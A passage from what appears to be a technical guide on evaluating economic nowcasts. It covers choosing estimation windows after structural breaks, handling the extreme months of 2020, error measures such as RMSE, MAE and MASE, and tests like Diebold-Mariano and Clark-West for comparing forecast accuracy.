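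He compared the expanding window with rolling windows of 20 and 40 observations, with weights that decline with age, and with an average of forecasts from windows of many lengths. He ran every experiment with both first releases and final figures as the target, and with both conventional training and Koenig and colleagues' method of training on early releases. This gave 108 cases for each type of revision. Across 10,000 runs per case, the expanding window was the most accurate method in 52 cases when revisions were news and in 55 when they were noise, while neither rolling window was the most accurate in any case.

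The expanding window did best when nothing changed or when only the size of the shocks changed, because old data still helped to estimate the coefficients. It did badly when the autoregressive coefficient jumped from 0.25 to 0.75, and in one version the 20-observation window's error was 13 percent smaller. Such a jump triples the mean of the series, and Hännikäinen considers changes of this size unlikely. A more important limitation is that when he extended the test to 20 periods after the break, declining weights and averaged windows beat the expanding window in most cases.

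He then tried the same methods on US data with vintages from the Philadelphia Fed. The table gives results for conventional training, scored against first releases. The first row is in percentage points of annualised growth, and the others show how much larger or smaller the error was than the expanding window's.

| Method | GDP growth, late 2008 to early 2011 | Inflation, 1982 to 1984 |
|---|---|---|
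| Expanding window, RMSE | 3.22 | 1.00 |
| Rolling window, 40 quarters | +5% | +35% |
| Rolling window, 20 quarters | +8% | +53% |
| Weights declining by 5% a quarter | +3% | +10% |
| Average over many windows | -0.2% | +22% |

For inflation, the alternatives' errors were 7.5 to 52.9 percent larger across both targets and both training methods. For GDP, the choice of window mattered less than the training data. Training on first releases reduced the expanding window's error by 14 percent, from 3.22 to 2.78.

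Each column covers only ten quarters, and Hännikäinen picked the two episodes by looking for sudden changes in a graph. The inflation result may also partly reflect the history of inflation. In 1982, the last 20 quarters had high inflation, while an expanding window also included the lower inflation of the 1960s. When inflation fell, the older data were a better guide than the recent data. Another of his results is consistent with this explanation. When he modelled the change in inflation instead of its level, which removes most of the influence of the past average, the 40-quarter window was 2 to 4 percent more accurate than the expanding one for the final figures.

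Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations are less favourable to expanding windows. They used samples of 100 to 200 observations with a break a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and predicted the next observation. When the autoregressive coefficient fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the expanding window was the worst of the methods tried. It was the best when there was no break, but most of the alternatives were almost as good and the weakest were only 2 or 3 percent worse.

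The difference in timing largely reconciles the two studies. Pesaran and Timmermann's breaks were at least 25 observations old, whereas Hännikäinen's were at most ten. In the shifting-mean example, the break-even shift with 100 observations falls from 0.46 to 0.23 as the number of new observations rises from 5 to 25, so a change too small to justify a short window after one year could justify one six years after the break.

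### Between the two extremes

Forecasters could also use a window that starts somewhat before the break. Pesaran and Timmermann show that this is often better than using only the data after it, because the earlier data can greatly reduce variance while adding only a little bias. For predictors that are independent of the errors, they find that the best window contains more pre-break data if the break is small or recent, or if the series became more volatile at the break.

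Clark and McCracken (2004), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts*, go a step further. They show that after a single break, the best strategy in theory is to average two forecasts, one from the expanding window and one from all the data since the break. For the shifting mean, their formula gives the expanding forecast a weight of

1/(1 + d²m(T - m)/(s²T))

The weight falls as the break gets larger or the new sample gets longer. With T = 100, m = 20 and s = 1, the excess squared errors are as follows.

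| Shift d | Expanding window | Last 20 only | Best single window | Best average of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.034 (53 observations) | 0.026 (61% expanding) |
| 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.040 (33 observations) | 0.030 (50% expanding) |
| 0.50 | 0.170 | 0.050 | 0.048 (22 observations) | 0.042 (20% expanding) |

At a shift of 0.25, the expanding-window and rolling-window forecasts each have an excess error of 0.050, but their simple average has an excess error of only 0.030. Averaging reduces both the bias of the expanding-window forecast, which is precise, and the noise of the rolling-window forecast, which is unbiased.

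These gains assume the forecaster knows when the break happened and how large it was. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, a standard test dated a large break at observation 62 on average, when it had occurred at observation 75. Their method of calculating the best window from the estimated break generally did slightly worse than discarding all data before the estimated date.

Clark and McCracken therefore also tried a simpler method that needs no break date. It shrinks the coefficients from a rolling window of fixed length towards those from the expanding window. In one simulated example with a break, a plain 40-observation rolling window reduced the mean squared error by 11 percent and the shrunken version reduced it by 5 percent. But the shrunken version beat the expanding window in 96 percent of the runs, against 84 percent for the plain rolling window. When the coefficients were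 stable, a plain 20-observation window raised the mean squared error by as much as 20 percent, while the shrunken versions never raised it by more than 0.3 percent.

They also made one-step forecasts of 12 real series, including US GDP growth, inflation, unemployment and stock returns and the GDP growth of six other countries, for 1976 to 1989 and 1990 to 2003. The expanding window was hard to beat, even though earlier research had found signs of instability in many of these series. For core inflation and stock returns, no other method did materially better in either period, and some had errors about 20 percent larger. Forecasts of the three-month interest rate show the risk of relying on a rolling window. Its root mean squared error was 3 percent larger than the expanding window's in the first period and 25 percent smaller in the second. With shrinkage, the error was less than 1 percent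 larger in the first period but only 7 percent smaller in the second. These results use final data, so they leave out the complications that Hännikäinen studied.

An expanding window is a sensible default for a macroeconomic nowcast with one or two hundred observations, with a rolling window alongside as a check. If the rolling window does clearly better over several years, shrinking one towards the other is safer than switching completely.

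Forecasters can also choose the window length with hindsight. *Forecasting under Long Memory and Nonstationarity* (2019) compared windows of 60 to 360 months for monthly inflation and judged 120 to 240 months a good choice. If someone now adopts 180 months and tests it on the same years of the same series, the choice of window already depends on the test period. Pesaran and Timmermann's cross-validation avoids this. At each origin, it sets aside the last part of the available data (a quarter of the sample in their simulations), tries every possible starting date for the window, and keeps the one with the smallest error.

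In factor models, the forecaster estimates both the factors and the coefficients on the same window. A short window makes both less precise, while a long one mixes old and new relationships among the indicators as well as between the indicators and the target. Djogbenou's method for choosing the window takes this into account. It compares the forecast from each candidate window with one from a longer pilot window, in which the coefficients can drift over time, and chooses the window whose forecast is closest to the pilot's. In simulations, the method substantially reduced the mean squared error.

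### The extreme months of 2020

A few observations from the spring of 2020 can dominate a regression, even though the mean of most series did not shift for long. In least squares, an observation's influence grows with the square of its predictor, so a month whose predictor is 20 times its usual size can count as much as 400 ordinary months.

Suppose a model predicts monthly growth from the previous month's growth. The true coefficient is 0.5, growth has a variance of 1, and the sample has 200 ordinary months. The products of each month's growth and the previous month's sum to about 100, and the squares of the previous month's growth sum to about 200, which gives the correct estimate of 0.5. Growth is then -20 in April, +10 in May and zero in June. The May row adds -20 × 10 = -200 to the products and 400 to the squares, and the June row adds another 100 to the squares. The estimate becomes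 (100 - 200)/(200 + 500), or -0.14, so the model now predicts a fall after every rise.

| | Expanding window | 60-month rolling window |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shock | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Soon after it | -0.14 | -0.31 |
| 100 ordinary months later | -0.06 | 0.50 |
| 200 ordinary months later | 0.00 | 0.50 |

An expanding window always keeps these rows, so their influence on the estimates fades only as new data are added. They distort a rolling window's estimates more at first, but have no effect once they drop out of the window. A replay that runs through 2020 can therefore make rolling windows look good for years afterwards, even if no relationship has changed.

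The simplest remedy is to drop the extreme rows from the estimation sample, which restores the 0.5 in this example. In the version of their paper published in 2024, Schorfheide and Song excluded the crisis months and did not change the model. The model's forecasts for the second quarter of 2020 were poor, but later ones were about as accurate as the median of the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Dropping the rows keeps them from distorting the coefficients, but predictions made during the crisis can still be badly wrong. In the example, the model still multiplies April's -20 by 0.5 and predicts a fall of 10 in May, when growth was actually +10.

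Lenza and Primiceri (2022), in *How to estimate a vector autoregression after March 2020*, say that dropping the pandemic months may be acceptable for estimating the coefficients, but they object to it for forecasting because a model estimated without such shocks may underestimate the uncertainty about the future. This matters most for nowcasters who publish a range around their estimate.

Down-weighting keeps the months but reduces their influence. If we divide the values in the May and June rows by 20, their contributions to the sums shrink by a factor of 400, and the estimate is 0.49. The forecaster can choose the divisor by hand or estimate within the model how much larger the shocks were in those months. The second approach lets the variance change over time, so the model's range can also widen when shocks are large. But the forecaster has to specify how quickly the variance returns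 to normal, based on very few observations.

*Modeling Macroeconomic Variations After COVID-19* tries two other approaches. One replaces the outliers with their pre-pandemic averages, and the other uses data on the pandemic itself to explain the outliers.

The replay should apply any remedy only from the date when a forecaster could have adopted it. In April 2020, nobody knew how many months would be extreme. By July 2020, Schorfheide and Song had published their comparison, so from then on a replay can reasonably exclude the pandemic months from the estimation sample.

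Besides affecting the final score, the same months can distort the coefficients and the choice of settings. With Attolico's 12-quarter validation window, the second quarter of 2020 affects the choice of settings for every nowcast from the third quarter of 2020 to the second quarter of 2023, which is 12 of the 26 nowcasts in the test. Because the validation score is a mean of squared errors, the settings that happened to suit that quarter could be chosen each time. A forecaster can check for this by leaving the quarter out of the validation score and seeing whether the chosen settings change.

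## Scoring one- and two-step-ahead errors

The replay leaves two stored predictions for each origin. Once the forecaster has decided which release counts as the outcome, the error e(τ, h) for origin τ and horizon h is, as before, the outcome minus the prediction, so a positive error means that the prediction was too low. With n origins, the two usual summaries are

MAE(h) = (1/n) Σ |e(τ, h)|

RMSE(h) = √((1/n) Σ e(τ, h)²)

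Each horizon gets its own pair of scores, and both horizons should cover the same reference periods. If the horizon 1 predictions run from May 2020 to April 2022, the horizon 2 predictions from the same origins run from June 2020 to May 2022. Only the horizon 1 errors then include the rebound of May 2020, which alone may make horizon 1 look worse than horizon 2. Scoring both horizons on June 2020 to April 2022 avoids this.

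### How the two averages disagree

Here are two models with six errors each, ignoring their signs.

| Errors | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 | 1.67 | 2.24 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The first model has a lower MAE but a higher RMSE than the second. The square of the RMSE equals the square of the MAE plus the variance of the absolute errors (5 = 2.78 + 2.22 for the first model), so the RMSE is higher than the MAE whenever the errors differ in size. If errors follow a normal distribution around zero, the RMSE is about 1.25 times the MAE. A much higher ratio usually means that a few large errors account for much of the RMSE. Koenig and colleagues' best model, with an MAE of 1.14 and an RMSE of 1.40, has a ratio of 1.23, so its RMSE does not depend on one or two very large errors.

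The MAE suits a user for whom an error of 4 is twice as bad as an error of 2, and the RMSE suits one for whom it is four times as bad. Few users know precisely how much worse a larger error is for them, and reporting both measures takes one extra column.

### Predicting the mean or the median

The two scores also reward different predictions. If an outcome is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4, its median is 0 and its mean is 4.

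| Prediction | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the median) | 4.0 | 40 |
| 4 (the mean) | 4.8 | 24 |

Suppose the outcome is 0 with probability 0.6 and 10 with probability 0.4. If we raise the prediction slightly above 0, the absolute error grows with probability 0.6 and shrinks by the same amount with probability 0.4, so the expected absolute error rises. The best prediction under absolute error is therefore the median, which is 0. Squared error gives more weight to large misses, which moves the best prediction up to the mean, 4.

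Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, shows that scoring mean forecasts by absolute error can rank an uninformed forecaster above an informed one. He simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset value that is usually small and occasionally very large. One forecaster knew the process and predicted the true mean for each day, while a "pessimist" predicted 0.05 every day. The pessimist had the lower mean absolute error (0.96 against 0.97), but the informed forecaster had the lower mean squared error (5.07 against 7.61). Absolute error rewards predicting the median, and when the informed forecaster did so, the mean absolute error fell to 0.86.

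Gneiting concludes that evaluators should either tell forecasters the score in advance or ask them for a specific quantity, such as the mean, and use a score that matches it. In a replay, the same person often builds the model and picks the score, so choosing the score before seeing the results is enough. Least squares estimates a mean, so the RMSE is the natural match for most nowcasting regressions.

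For monthly growth in normal times, the mean and the median are close, so the choice between them hardly matters. It does matter for skewed targets, such as counts of disease cases, and for series with many zeros. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) warns that when a series is often zero, a score based on absolute errors would favour always forecasting zero. The choice can also matter when a model predicts logarithms. If its errors are normal, converting the prediction back to the original units gives the median, which is 12 percent below the mean when the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in logs.

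### Quartiles of the errors

An average can also misrepresent the error in a typical month. If one model has errors of 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 13 and another has six errors of 2, the first has a higher mean absolute error (3 against 2) but a lower median (1 against 2). A user who consults the nowcast every month and can tolerate a rare large error might reasonably prefer the first model.

The quartiles divide the sorted errors into four equal groups. The first model's three quartiles are all 1, so they don't show its error of 13 and need to be reported with the mean. Reporting the largest error and its date also helps. With 24 origins, only six errors lie beyond each outer quartile, so small differences between two models' quartiles mean little.

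Quartiles of the signed errors also show bias. If the quartiles are -0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, the predictions were too low in well over half of the months, which a table of absolute errors would not show.

Quartiles of past errors are not quantile forecasts, though the names invite confusion. The quartiles describe a finished record of single-number predictions. A quantile forecast is itself a prediction, for example that growth has a 25 percent chance of falling below 1.0, and it needs its own score. In the simplest version of the function that Gneiting gives, the score for a forecast x of the α-quantile and an outcome y is

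(1 - α)(x - y) if x is at or above y, and α(y - x) if x is below it

With α = 0.25 and a forecast of x = 1.0, an outcome of 0.2 gives a score of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, but an outcome of 1.8 gives only 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. Because the penalty is three times as large when the forecast is too high, the forecaster does best by choosing the level that outcomes fall below a quarter of the time. At α = 0.5, the score is half the absolute error.

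A forecaster can add the lower and upper quartiles of past signed errors to the latest nowcast to get a range that should contain half of the outcomes. To test this range in the replay, the forecaster must calculate the quartiles at each forecast origin using only errors whose outcomes had been published by then.

### Several series on one scale

Many replays predict several targets at once, and evaluators may be tempted to report a single overall error figure. In this invented example, two models predict three export series, measured in millions of pounds.

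| Series | Average monthly change before the test | MAE, model A | MAE, model B | Scaled, A | Scaled, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery | 150 | 90 | 100 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Footwear | 5 | 6 | 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| Toys | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Average | | 33.3 | 35.0 | 0.93 | 0.59 |

If the forecaster averages the absolute errors over the three series at each origin and then averages over the origins, model A has the lower mean error, 33.3 against 35.0. Yet model B halves the error on two of the series and is only 11 percent worse on the third, machinery, which supplies at least 90 percent of both models' total error. Quartiles over the origins would also mostly reflect the machinery errors. Averaging over the origins first gives the same overall means, but it leaves a separate MAE for each series, which the forecaster can rescale before combining them.

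A few series can also dominate the RMSE in large collections. Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, cite Chatfield's finding that five of the 1,001 series in a forecasting competition dominated the RMSE rankings. They split a sample of the competition's series into groups and checked whether each error measure ranked the forecasting methods similarly across groups. The average rank correlation was only 0.20 for the RMSE, against 0.70 for the share of series on which a method beat a no-change forecast. That share is reliable partly because it ignores the size of the errors, so it cannot replace the other measures.

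Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, propose dividing every error by the mean absolute error of one-step no-change forecasts in the estimation sample. For the export series, this divisor is the average size of the monthly change before the test period. The mean of the absolute scaled errors is called the MASE. A value of 2 means that the errors were on average twice as large as those of the no-change forecasts in the estimation sample. In the table, model B now has the lower MASE, at 0.59 against 0.93.

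The MASE divisor is always based on one-step errors, so a MASE above 1 at horizon 2 does not necessarily mean the model has failed. If a series moves in independent monthly steps, the no-change rule's error is about 1.4 times as large two months ahead as one month ahead, and a model with a MASE of 1.2 at that horizon would beat it. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) makes the related criticism that scores from datasets with different forecast horizons are not comparable, and adds that a comparison with in-sample errors is hard to communicate.

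Dividing the model's MAE by the MAE of a simple benchmark rule at the same origins and horizon avoids both difficulties. A ratio below 1 means the model did better. Dividing the averages is safer than averaging the ratios of individual errors. Suppose the benchmark's errors are 0.1 and 4 and the model's are both 1. The individual ratios are 10 and 0.25, and their average of 5.1 makes the model look much worse than the benchmark, but the ratio of the MAEs is 0.49. Armstrong and Collopy, who used individual ratios, had to replace values below 0.01 or above 10 with those limits.

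A geometric mean is better than an arithmetic mean for combining such ratios across series, because a doubling and a halving cancel out. The arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25, which would count against the model. For the three export series, the geometric mean of the ratios of B's errors to A's is 0.65.

An RMSE ratio depends on the benchmark in its denominator. Attolico reports ratios for Singapore against three benchmarks: a no-change forecast, an autoregression with three lags and a dynamic factor model. Using several guards against making a model look good by comparing it only with a weak benchmark. Percentage errors are a poor way to score nowcasts of growth rates because they can be very large when growth is near zero. For example, a nowcast of 0.3 percent for growth of 0.1 percent is off by 200 percent.

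With fewer than about ten series, one table per series is better than any combined score. Readers can then see, for example, that one model is slightly worse on machinery and much better on the rest. If the user cares about total exports, the evaluation should score the error in the total, which gives large series more weight and lets errors in opposite directions cancel.

### When changes add up to levels

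Many models predict monthly changes, because changes are closer to stationary, while users want the level. The level prediction for horizon 2 is the last published level plus two predicted changes, so its error is the sum of two change errors:

level error at horizon 2 = change error at horizon 1 + change error at horizon 2

The two-step-ahead error in the level is the sum of the errors in the two monthly changes. If those errors are independent and have the same variance s², their sum has variance 2s² and a standard deviation √2 times as large as that of either error. A model that predicts each month's change equally well will therefore have an RMSE for levels about 41 percent higher at horizon 2 than at horizon 1. This increase comes from adding the errors and doesn't measure how well the model handles missing indicators.

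More generally, if the correlation between the two change errors is ρ, the variance is 2s²(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.5, the level error grows by 73 percent instead of 41. This can happen when a model misses a boom that lasts both months. With ρ = -0.5, the level error does not grow. A large shipment that leaves port in July instead of August would have this effect, because it raises one change and lowers the next.

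The formula assumes the starting level is right. In the exports example from the first section, the latest figure available on 28 August was 101, for June. The agency later revised it to 98. Suppose a model predicts a fall of 1 in each of the next two months, and we score it against today's data.

| | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted change | -1 | -1 |
| Change in today's data | -1 | -2 |
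| Error in the change | 0 | -1 |
| Predicted level | 100 | 99 |
| Level in today's data | 97 | 95 |
| Error in the level | -3 | -4 |

The model predicted July's change exactly but missed the level by 3, because the revision to June carries over to both horizons. A replay that scores levels on revised data should therefore also show the errors in changes. It should also compare the model's errors at each horizon with a benchmark's errors at the same horizon, since the no-change rule's level errors accumulate in the same way.

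### Accuracy by information date

Horizons are measured in reference periods, so a quarterly target can stay at horizon 1 for three months while new indicators arrive every week. A pseudo real-time evaluation should therefore also group errors by information date, meaning how far the forecast date is from the target quarter.

Hopp's 2022 study for UNCTAD, *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting*, tests twelve methods on quarterly US GDP growth in three test periods (1972–1983, 2005–2010, and 2016 to the third quarter of 2021). Each method nowcasts every quarter from artificial vintages at the same five distances as in Hopp's earlier study of world trade. The benchmark is an ARMA model, which uses only GDP's own past values and past errors. For four of the methods, the table gives the MAE in the first test period as a share of the benchmark's. The Bayesian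 VAR predicts all series jointly from their past and shrinks its coefficients to prevent overfitting. The LSTM is a neural network with a memory for earlier periods, and the boosted trees add up many small decision trees.

| Information date | Bayesian VAR | Dynamic factor model | LSTM | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two months before | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| One month before | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
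| Last month of the quarter | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| One month after | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Two months after | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The boosted trees' average of 0.87 describes none of their results well. They were no better than the benchmark during the quarter, but two months after it ended their error was less than half the benchmark's. The first official GDP figure is already out by then. Hopp keeps this date because that figure is subject to revision, but the date is useless to someone who wants to anticipate the first release. Without it, the trees' average rises to 0.97.

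The ratios also change when the benchmark's error changes. The Bayesian VAR appears to get worse between the second and third rows, despite having more data, but this may only mean that the ARMA model improved. The table should also include the benchmark's own error at each date, which would show whether the VAR's error actually rose.

By average MAE, the Bayesian VAR came first in the earliest test period and the LSTM in the other two. The comparison was not quite even, because the ARMA model and the two kinds of VAR had their coefficients updated with new data, while the other methods, including the LSTM, kept those from before the test period. Hopp thinks the advantage is small because the training samples cover decades, but that is a generous assumption for the last years of a twelve-year test. The LSTM's results look more impressive given that it was not updated.

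Besides accuracy at each information date, Hopp measured how much each nowcast moved from one date to the next. A nowcast that moves a lot is harder to use, even if its final value is good. In the last test period, the Bayesian VAR's nowcast moved by 0.52 percentage points on average and the LSTM's by 0.30.

Later comparisons have not confirmed Hopp's ranking. Random forests had been worse than the ARMA benchmark on average in 2005–2010, but they performed best for Dutch GDP in *Nowcasting GDP using machine learning methods* (Kant, Pick and de Winter, 2022), according to the literature review by Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn. *Monthly GDP nowcasting with Machine Learning and Unstructured Data* (2024) found that boosted trees and two penalised linear regressions reduced the RMSE for Peru's monthly GDP by around 20 to 25 percent compared with an autoregression and factor models.

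In their own tests on six countries, published in December 2025, Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn found that a dynamic factor model did best in two countries, a penalised linear regression in two, and a bridge equation (an ordinary regression on indicators converted to quarterly frequency) in the other two. The bridge equation had a smaller RMSE than the LSTM in all six. Because these tests assume complete indicators, they can't show which method works best with early and patchy data. Countries, indicators and test periods differ between the studies, so doing best in one of them is not enough reason to adopt a method.

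### With and without extreme months

Hopp's last test period has 23 quarters, 16 of them before 2020. The ARMA model was the best of the twelve methods over those 16 quarters but the worst over the full period, so its ranking depended on the seven quarters from 2020 onward.

Siliverstovs examines the same effect for the euro area in *The bewildering effects of COVID-19 and other recessions on forecast accuracy measurements*. He replayed a dynamic factor model with five monthly indicators from 2006 to the third quarter of 2020 and compared it with a forecast equal to the historical average of GDP growth. The figures below are mean squared errors. The rows for all quarters follow from his results for expansions and recessions.

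| Quarters | Number | Historical average | Factor model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansions | 45 | 0.066 | 0.088 | +33% |
| Recessions before 2020 | 11 | 2.146 | 0.577 | -73% |
| All before 2020 | 56 | 0.47 | 0.18 | -61% |
| Recessions including 2020 | 14 | 24.482 | 9.030 | -63% |
| All including 2020 | 59 | 5.86 | 2.21 | -62% |

The overall advantage of about 60 percent comes entirely from recessions. The three quarters from 2020 account for 92 percent of each model's total squared error, so the bottom row depends almost entirely on three observations. Siliverstovs calls the factor model's superiority illusory and says that without recessions nobody would consider using it.

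In expansions, the factor model's RMSE was 0.30 percentage points, against 0.26 for the other model, a difference that few users would notice. In the recessions before 2020, it was 0.76 against 1.46. People need a nowcast most when the economy turns, and they cannot switch models in advance because they don't yet know that a recession has begun. The factor model is therefore probably the better choice for most of them, but a reader who sees only the 61 percent figure would wrongly expect an improvement in an ordinary quarter.

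Every score should appear at least twice, once for all periods and once without the extreme ones. Attolico reports errors for the whole test period, for the periods before, during and after the pandemic, and for all quarters except those in the pandemic. The forecaster should choose which dates to exclude from the calendar or the behaviour of the target before looking at the models' errors, because dropping the months in which a favoured model failed would make it look better than it is. Results for the extreme months alone are not enough either, because a model that always predicts a slump will do well in a sample of slumps.

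The exclusion usually has to cover more than the extreme months. The collapse in the second quarter of 2020 led Hopp's ARMA model to predict another large decline for the third quarter, when growth was the highest on record. The monthly model in the earlier example, which predicted a fall of 10 for May 2020, would also carry part of that error into its horizon 2 prediction for June. Excluding the same block of several months for both horizons and all models keeps these errors out of the scores.

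Splitting a score into sub-periods also exposes mistakes, because the mean squared error for the whole period must equal the average of the sub-periods' mean squared errors, weighted by their lengths. Akepanidtaworn and Akepanidtaworn report that no model beat their benchmark in India, Mauritius or Vietnam in 2020–2022. For Mauritius, they give the benchmark's RMSE, in log growth, as 0.08 for 2018–2024 and 0.01 for 2020–2022. Its RMSE in the remaining quarters would have to be about 0.11, so a model that uses only past GDP would have been ten times as accurate during the pandemic as outside it. The benchmark's pandemic figures are probably wrong, so the finding that no model beat it in these three countries is doubtful.

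A forecaster can find influential periods without choosing dates in advance by subtracting the model's squared error from the benchmark's in each period and plotting the running total. Welch and Goyal introduced this plot in 2008, and Siliverstovs recommends it in the working paper *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy* (2021). A steady upward slope means the model is usually a little better, while a flat line with one jump means a single period accounts for the result.

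## Testing whether one method is really better

Suppose an old export model has a mean absolute error of £200 million in a replay with 48 monthly origins, and a new one has an error of £180 million. A 10 percent improvement would be worth having, but the gap may only reflect which 48 months were in the test. To judge this, forecasters estimate how much the gap would vary by chance if the two models were equally accurate.

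### The Diebold-Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano (1994), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy*, proposed the test that most forecasters use. At each origin τ, the forecaster subtracts the new model's loss from the old model's to get d(τ). The loss can be the absolute error, the squared error or another score. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

DM = d̄ / √(V/n), with V = γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

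Here n is the number of origins, γ₀ is the variance of the differences, and γⱼ is the covariance between differences j origins apart. If the two methods are equally accurate, the statistic roughly follows a standard normal distribution in a long replay, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5 percent level. Hansen and Timmermann attribute the test's instant success to its simplicity and the wide range of loss functions it works with.

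Taking the difference between the two models' losses removes a lot of noise, because a surprise that neither model could foresee raises both losses. If each model's absolute errors have a standard deviation of 200 and the two sets have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has a standard deviation of 89. If the absolute errors were uncorrelated, it would be 283.

In the example, the average difference is 20. Suppose the differences have a standard deviation of 90. If they are uncorrelated over time, the standard error is 90/√48 = 13.0 and the statistic is 1.54, which is not significant. Allowing for correlation weakens the evidence further.

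### Overlapping errors

Consecutive errors at horizon 2 overlap, meaning that the same surprise can affect both. In the exports example, the horizon 2 prediction made on 28 August is for August, and the one made on 28 September is for September. If a port strike cuts exports in August, it causes an error in the first prediction. It can also cause one in the second, because the August figure is still unpublished on 28 September. Horizon 1 errors don't overlap in this way, because the figure for the month before the target is already known.

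Errors h steps ahead can be correlated with the h - 1 errors before them, even if the model is correct, so at horizon 2 the forecaster should include γ₁ in the variance. If the loss differences have a correlation of 0.3 from one origin to the next, giving this lag full weight raises V from 8,100 to 8,100 × (1 + 2 × 0.3) = 12,960.

Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, added a correction for short replays. It multiplies the statistic by

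√((n + 1 - 2h + h(h - 1)/n)/n)

and takes the threshold from Student's t distribution with n - 1 degrees of freedom, which is slightly higher than the normal one. For 48 origins and horizon 2, the factor is 0.97. For 12 origins, it would be 0.87.

| Calculation | Standard error | Statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring correlation | 13.0 | 1.54 |
| With correlation of 0.3 at one lag | 16.4 | 1.22 |
| With the short-replay correction as well | 17.0 | 1.18 |

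Two equally accurate models would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The 95 percent interval for the true gain runs from about -14 to 54, so the new model could be somewhat worse or more than a quarter better. This is weak evidence of an improvement, but it does not show that the models are equally good. If the true gain were 20, a replay of 48 months would detect it less than a quarter of the time. The forecaster would need about 130 months for an average gain of 20 to reach significance.

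The weight on each lag also matters. The common Newey-West method gives less weight to more distant lags. With one lag, it gives that lag half weight, which would raise the uncorrected 1.22 to 1.35. With full weight, the estimated variance becomes negative if the correlation at one lag is below -0.5, which cannot happen with Newey-West weights. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that full weight frequently produces negative estimates when forecasts several steps ahead are tested in short replays.

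Short replays can also make the test produce too many false positives. In *Tests of Equal Predictive Ability with Real-Time Data*, Clark and McCracken (2007) simulated comparisons of equally accurate models, using a test with Newey-West weights and no short-replay correction. The false positive rate should have been 5 percent. In one typical set-up with 40 origins, it was 7 percent for forecasts one quarter ahead and 12 percent for forecasts of the next four quarters. Across all set-ups without noisy revisions, the highest rate was 28 percent.

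The test also assumes that the average difference is stable over time. Siliverstovs's factor model clearly violates this assumption, because it was much better than the historical average in recessions and slightly worse in expansions. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that when the average moves, the usual variance estimate includes the movement as if it were persistent noise, which makes the standard error too large, so the test can miss real differences. They propose a modified statistic with a different variance estimate. In a short replay, a plot of the running total of the differences at least shows whether the average moves.

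### Many nowcasts of the same quarter

Forecasters often predict each quarter many times as new data arrive. Eight monthly estimates for each of 41 quarters give 328 errors, but there are only 41 outcomes. If the economy unexpectedly contracts in one of those quarters, all eight estimates will probably be too high.

Suppose the loss differences for the same quarter have a correlation of ρ and those for different quarters are unrelated. Then m estimates of one quarter contain as much information as

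m/(1 + (m - 1)ρ)

independent ones. With m = 8 and ρ = 0.8, this is 1.2, so the 328 errors are worth about 50 independent ones. A forecaster who treated all 328 as independent would make the standard error 2.6 times too small, and a true statistic of 1.2 would look like a highly significant 3.1.

The simplest solution is to test each information date separately, with one error per quarter. To test the average over all dates, the forecaster can average the differences within each quarter and then apply the test to the 41 averages.

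### When one model contains the other

Many nowcasting papers compare an autoregression with the same autoregression plus some indicators. The smaller model is nested in the larger one, because setting the indicators' coefficients to zero gives the smaller model. If the indicators are useless, estimating their coefficients adds noise to the larger model's forecasts, which biases the ordinary test against that model.

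Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, remove this bias. Let p₁ and p₂ be the predictions of the small and large models, and e₁ and e₂ their errors. Since e₂ = e₁ + (p₁ - p₂), the difference in squared errors is

e₁² - e₂² = -2e₁(p₁ - p₂) - (p₁ - p₂)²

If the extra indicators are useless, the first term on the right should average about zero. The second can never be positive, and it measures the noise that the larger model adds. Clark and West add it back and test whether the average of

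f = e₁² - e₂² + (p₁ - p₂)²

is above zero. The forecaster divides this average by its standard error, allowing for overlap beyond one step, and compares the result with 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

Clark and West ran both tests at the 10 percent level in 48 sets of one-step forecast simulations. The median rate of false positives was less than 1 percent for the ordinary test and about 8 percent for the adjusted one. A test that almost never gives a false positive also misses many useful indicators.

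However, the Clark-West test doesn't show that the larger model predicts better, because a model can pass it with a higher RMSE than its benchmark. Suppose growth turns out to be 1.2, the small model predicted 1.0 and the large one predicted 1.6. The large model's squared error is higher (0.16 against 0.04), yet f is 0.04 - 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.24, which counts in its favour. Its indicators moved the forecast in the right direction, but too far. Passing with a higher RMSE suggests that the indicators contain information, and perhaps that the forecaster should shrink their coefficients.

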